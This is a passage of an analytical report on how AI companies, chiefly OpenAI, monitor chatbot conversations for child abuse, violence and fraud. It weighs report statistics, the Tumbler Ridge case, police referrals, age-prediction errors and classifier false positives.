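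They are right that stopping can also harm children. Statistics on the harm done by privacy protections omit children whose abuse nobody detects, just as Meta's error rate omits people who are too ashamed to appeal. Parliament's targeted orders would not fully solve this problem, because authorities need a reason to suspect someone before they can issue one, and a flag may be the first sign police receive. Several governments also doubt that the orders would add much, since police already have other ways to investigate known suspects.

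But this reply is most persuasive when scanning for known images, where reviewers reject few flags and each removal spares the person shown from further circulation of the image. Scanning for grooming could do more good, because a timely flag could prevent abuse altogether, but moderators have to read more innocent conversations and there is little evidence of how often flags arrive in time.

The fairest solution is to put the burden of proof on those who can collect the evidence. Companies can count the flags their reviewers reject, and police can record which report started each case. The EU could make any further extension of the exemption depend on companies completing its standard form, which none of them used for 2024. If the December talks fail, companies and governments will have about 16 months to produce the missing figures before the exemption expires again.

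## Monitoring of conversations with AI systems

The EU's scanning rules concern messages that people send to one another. Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT need the plain text of users' messages to produce replies, so they have easy access to what users write. They search it for child exploitation, planned violence and fraud.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flags conversations with classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and "reasoning models" (language models that work through a problem before answering). According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read the flagged conversation alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company tells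 the police.

OpenAI promises less in its general moderation policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026. Under this policy, staff "may review" flagged content, and the company "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. Users who misuse the complaints process may face action.

The rules on child exploitation are stricter. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company checks uploads against known abuse material and runs Thorn's classifier on them to find new material. The company reports uploads of abuse material and requests for it to NCMEC, and bans the accounts. In November 2026 it added a milder first response for people who try to find such material in ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that these users see a warning, lose the conversation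 and can't use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated attempts may lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

The usual penalty for fraud is a ban. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes bans on romance scammers and on people posing as law firms and US officials. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Many honest people use it for the same purpose, so a single message is seldom enough to tell a scammer from someone writing to a date in a second language. The published cases include only users whom investigators had already tied to scams, so they don't show how many honest users came under suspicion.

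### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of reports to NCMEC and government requests for data, but no figures for mistaken bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate moderation data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to report complaints and indicate how often their automated tools make mistakes.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks. One came from a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had published no threshold for either referral, so outsiders can't tell whether the company followed a rule or made an exception.

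Google's reviewers rejected 0.54% of hash matches in 2024, but that figure covers private messages in the EU. It doesn't measure how often Google wrongly flags conversations with its chatbot, Gemini, where much of the content to be judged is text.

The three companies have started to develop shared practices. AiSeek's *OpenAIの画像検出ツール、同程度の虐待画像を見つけつつ人手確認を48％削減* (2026) reports that they commissioned guidance on what to do when child abuse comes to light in an AI system. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, recently published the guidance.

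In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organisations. The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on performance across demographic groups, precision in live use and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers.

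OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That would nearly double precision and spare many innocent users from having a stranger open their pictures. But the comparison doesn't show whether precision rose from 5% to about 10%, for example, or from 40% to 77%.

Early partners reported very different results. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The Newsroom America report gives no reason for the difference. The two services have different users, and fal counted only high-confidence flags. A company may also need more evidence to ban someone than to confirm a flag.

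### More reports, counted differently

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports. At that pace, its total for the year would equal about 1.2% of all the reports NCMEC received in 2025.

| Period | Reports | Items of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

TechStory calls the first jump in reports a sign of the growth of AI platforms and of new moderation problems. The number of reports rose 79-fold in a year, but the number of items rose only 23-fold. OpenAI put more than three items in the average report in 2024 and about one in 2025, which accounts for part of the jump. OpenAI also says that several reports can concern the same user or picture, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The rest of the increase could reflect more users, better detection or more abuse,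 but the totals aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

Report totals can be misleading. Amazon's scan of AI training data produced nearly 15 times as many reports in 2025 as OpenAI sent in the first half of that year, but only about 4,400 of Amazon's reports remained after the company reviewed them.

Scanning training data for abuse images differs from monitoring conversations because a picture copied from the web is usually not linked to a customer. A false report therefore wastes investigators' time but is unlikely to lead police to an innocent person, and a correct report gives investigators little to pursue. Scanning can still be worthwhile because removing abuse images makes it harder for a model to learn to produce them. A company can get that benefit by deleting doubtful pictures without reporting each one. OpenAI says it reports "confirmed" material from its training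 data, which suggests that it checks the material first.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured 27 others.

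At the time, OpenAI's reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others, as Gizmodo had described in *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Edelson, an American law firm, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that some of those who read the posts wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson's account relies on the Wall Street Journal.

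Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa after the shooting. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to him that the company would now refer the same account to the police. She said its criteria had become "more flexible" because a user may not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

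O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had begun to loosen them before anyone died in Tumbler Ridge, and the shooting wasn't the only cause of the change. Public pressure then produced the further commitments. The published standard required a risk of "serious physical harm" before the shooting, but only "harm" by April 2026. This may just be looser phrasing, but a reviewer could read it as covering more cases.

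Judging whether the old threshold was too high requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were ten, referring all of them to the police seems an easy choice. If there were 10,000, the police would have had to guess eight months in advance which user would hurt someone. OpenAI could count the accounts it banned for violent content that year and have outside experts compare a sample with this account.

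The ban achieved little because the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for openness about how companies make these decisions instead of a broader duty to call the police. Openness wouldn't have stopped the attack either, but it would help outsiders see whether the new threshold catches additional dangerous people or mostly people who are just angry.

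### Two arrests

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give the referrals' outcomes, the countries involved or a figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell how much reporting has grown since Tumbler Ridge.

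One of OpenAI's two examples was a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt. He must therefore have been arrested in late June, so his case can't have begun with one of the 200 referrals.

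A Florida case gives stronger evidence that a referral can help. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI tipped off the police, who visited her and learned that he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. She had kept screenshots, so the police could compare what he had written to ChatGPT with what he had done. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

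In both cases, investigators reportedly received only the user's side of the conversation. The Brazilian man's lawyer objects to this, and he has a point. ChatGPT's replies could show that the user was writing a story with it, or that it had encouraged him to turn a vague thought into a plan. They could also make the user look worse, for instance if he kept going after a refusal. OpenAI's reviewers read conversations in context because the meaning depends on it, and the police need that context for the same reason.

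OpenAI announces in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* that it now also offers help to investigators. AiSeek describes planned tools that would sort long chat logs and arrange events in order. A timeline built from only part of a conversation could make investigators more likely to overlook what is missing.

### Adults treated as teenagers

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users get a restricted version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. An adult restricted by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Such companies typically ask for a selfie or an identity document, and a user seeking private advice may be unwilling to provide either.

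It is unclear how many adults this affects. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October announcement gives no figures for users placed in the teen version by mistake. O'Leary wrote that "hundreds of millions" of people use OpenAI's products. If 500 million of them were adults, a 1% false positive rate would put five million in the wrong version. Counting only the adults who complete the Persona check would give too low a figure, since some will put up with the restrictions or leave instead.

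ChatGPT's age prediction is probably much more likely to mistake a 19-year-old for a minor than a 40-year-old. This is an inference from software that estimates age from photographs, and ChatGPT's system need not rely on faces. OpenAI could test the system on users who have already verified their ages and publish the errors for each year of age from 16 to 25, although people who choose to verify may differ from other users.

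The consequences of a wrong age estimate are also growing. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that teenagers would receive less practical information about weapons and security systems, even without any sign of violent intent. A hunter or a locksmith whom the software mistakes for a teenager would lose useful answers. That is a much smaller harm than a ban, and a reasonable one if the restrictions protect many children, but nobody outside the company can yet check whether they do.

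### Fiction, research and survivors' accounts

OpenAI bans users who try to get ChatGPT to write fiction that puts minors in sexually inappropriate or abusive situations, and reports them to NCMEC when apparent abuse material is involved. Some users present requests for sexual material as stories, but a novelist writing about how an abuser gains a family's trust, or a survivor who wants help describing her own childhood, could send a request containing the same sentences.

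As with advertisements for sex work, whether a flag on the survivor's text is an error depends on whether the company is trying to find prohibited stories or dangerous people. OpenAI's distinction between a ban and a report to NCMEC helps because it avoids treating every prohibited story as evidence of a crime.

A language model could avoid some mistakes that a hash or an image classifier can't. The San Francisco father's photographs reached Google without explanation. If he had uploaded them to a chatbot, he would probably have asked about the swelling, and the model could have taken the question into account. Offenders can ask the same question, so a company that trusted such explanations too readily would miss real abuse.

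In OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, two models that classify text by reasoning from a written policy had F1 scores of about 79% and 80% on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations used to test moderation software. F1 combines precision and recall. A classifier would score 80% if one in five of its flags was wrong and it missed one in five harmful messages, or if it missed nothing and a third of its flags were wrong. Newer models may do better, and toxic language is a different target from child exploitation. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform these models.

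When a classifier works from a written policy, a company can correct a bad rule by rewriting it, without collecting new training examples. But an auditor then needs to know which version of the policy was in force, because an error rate measured before an edit may not apply afterward. Child-safety systems are even harder to test in the United States, where OpenAI says the law forbids researchers from probing a model with even simulated abuse material.

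Wilde's argument that some error rates are undefined is more convincing for threats than for images, where it seemed too strong because an image either shows abuse or doesn't. A man who describes an attack may not have decided whether to carry it out. If police arrest him, nobody will learn what he would have done, so the absence of violence doesn't show whether the referral was correct or a false alarm.

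Researchers could measure how consistently people apply a policy by giving the same conversations to several trained reviewers, including some who work with survivors or write fiction, and publishing how often the reviewers disagree. If the reviewers split on a third of the cases, a model's reported accuracy of 95% would mean little.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson | Basis |
|---|---|
| Report totals are a poor measure of abuse found | Shown by data on AI services |
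| Reporting before review can swamp investigators | Shown by data on AI training scans, inferred for conversations |
| A classifier's results can vary from one service to another | Suggested by two AI services that used different measures |
| A notorious miss increases pressure to report | Shown by one case at an AI service |
| Most flags for rare crimes are wrong unless false positives are extremely rare | Inferred from older systems and probability theory |
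| Reviewers sometimes confirm the software's mistakes | Inferred from older systems |
| Appeals uncover only some wrongful bans | Inferred from older systems |

Even accurate software can flag mostly innocent people when a crime is rare, and this probably matters most for threats. If 1,000 of a service's 500 million users were planning serious violence, software that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 900 dangerous people and about 50,000 innocent ones. If reviewers mistakenly referred even 1% of those innocent people to the police, that would be about 500 referrals, more than twice as many as OpenAI made in a quarter. OpenAI's lower total suggests that it filters more strictly than this, or flags far fewer people to begin with.

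Careful filtering takes time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. Long conversations add to the work, and CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has admitted its safety features become less reliable in long conversations. A lower threshold for flagging messages would add to the backlog.

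Appeals may work even less well for AI conversations than on social media. Meta's wrongly banned users could point to a post or a picture, but someone OpenAI bans over a long conversation may not know which part caused the ban, and may have to show a stranger very private messages to explain them. Fear of that could keep people from appealing, though there is no direct evidence yet of how often it does.

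Lawsuits push companies towards lower thresholds. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its teen version while facing a series of lawsuits over harm to young people, some of whom had died. Several US states also subpoenaed the company over users' safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Families can sue over a warning sign that a company missed, but a person wrongly reported may never find out, and someone who stopped asking for help for fear of being reported has no obvious case to bring. A company that considers only its legal risk will therefore give more weight to misses than to false alarms.

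A company can respond to that pressure without calling the police more often. It can set a low threshold for warnings, helpline numbers and brief pauses, which do little harm when triggered by mistake, and a high one for bans and police referrals. OpenAI already uses several of these milder responses. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could show whether the balance is right if it includes the number of flags at each stage, the share that reviewers dismissed and what the police found after each referral.
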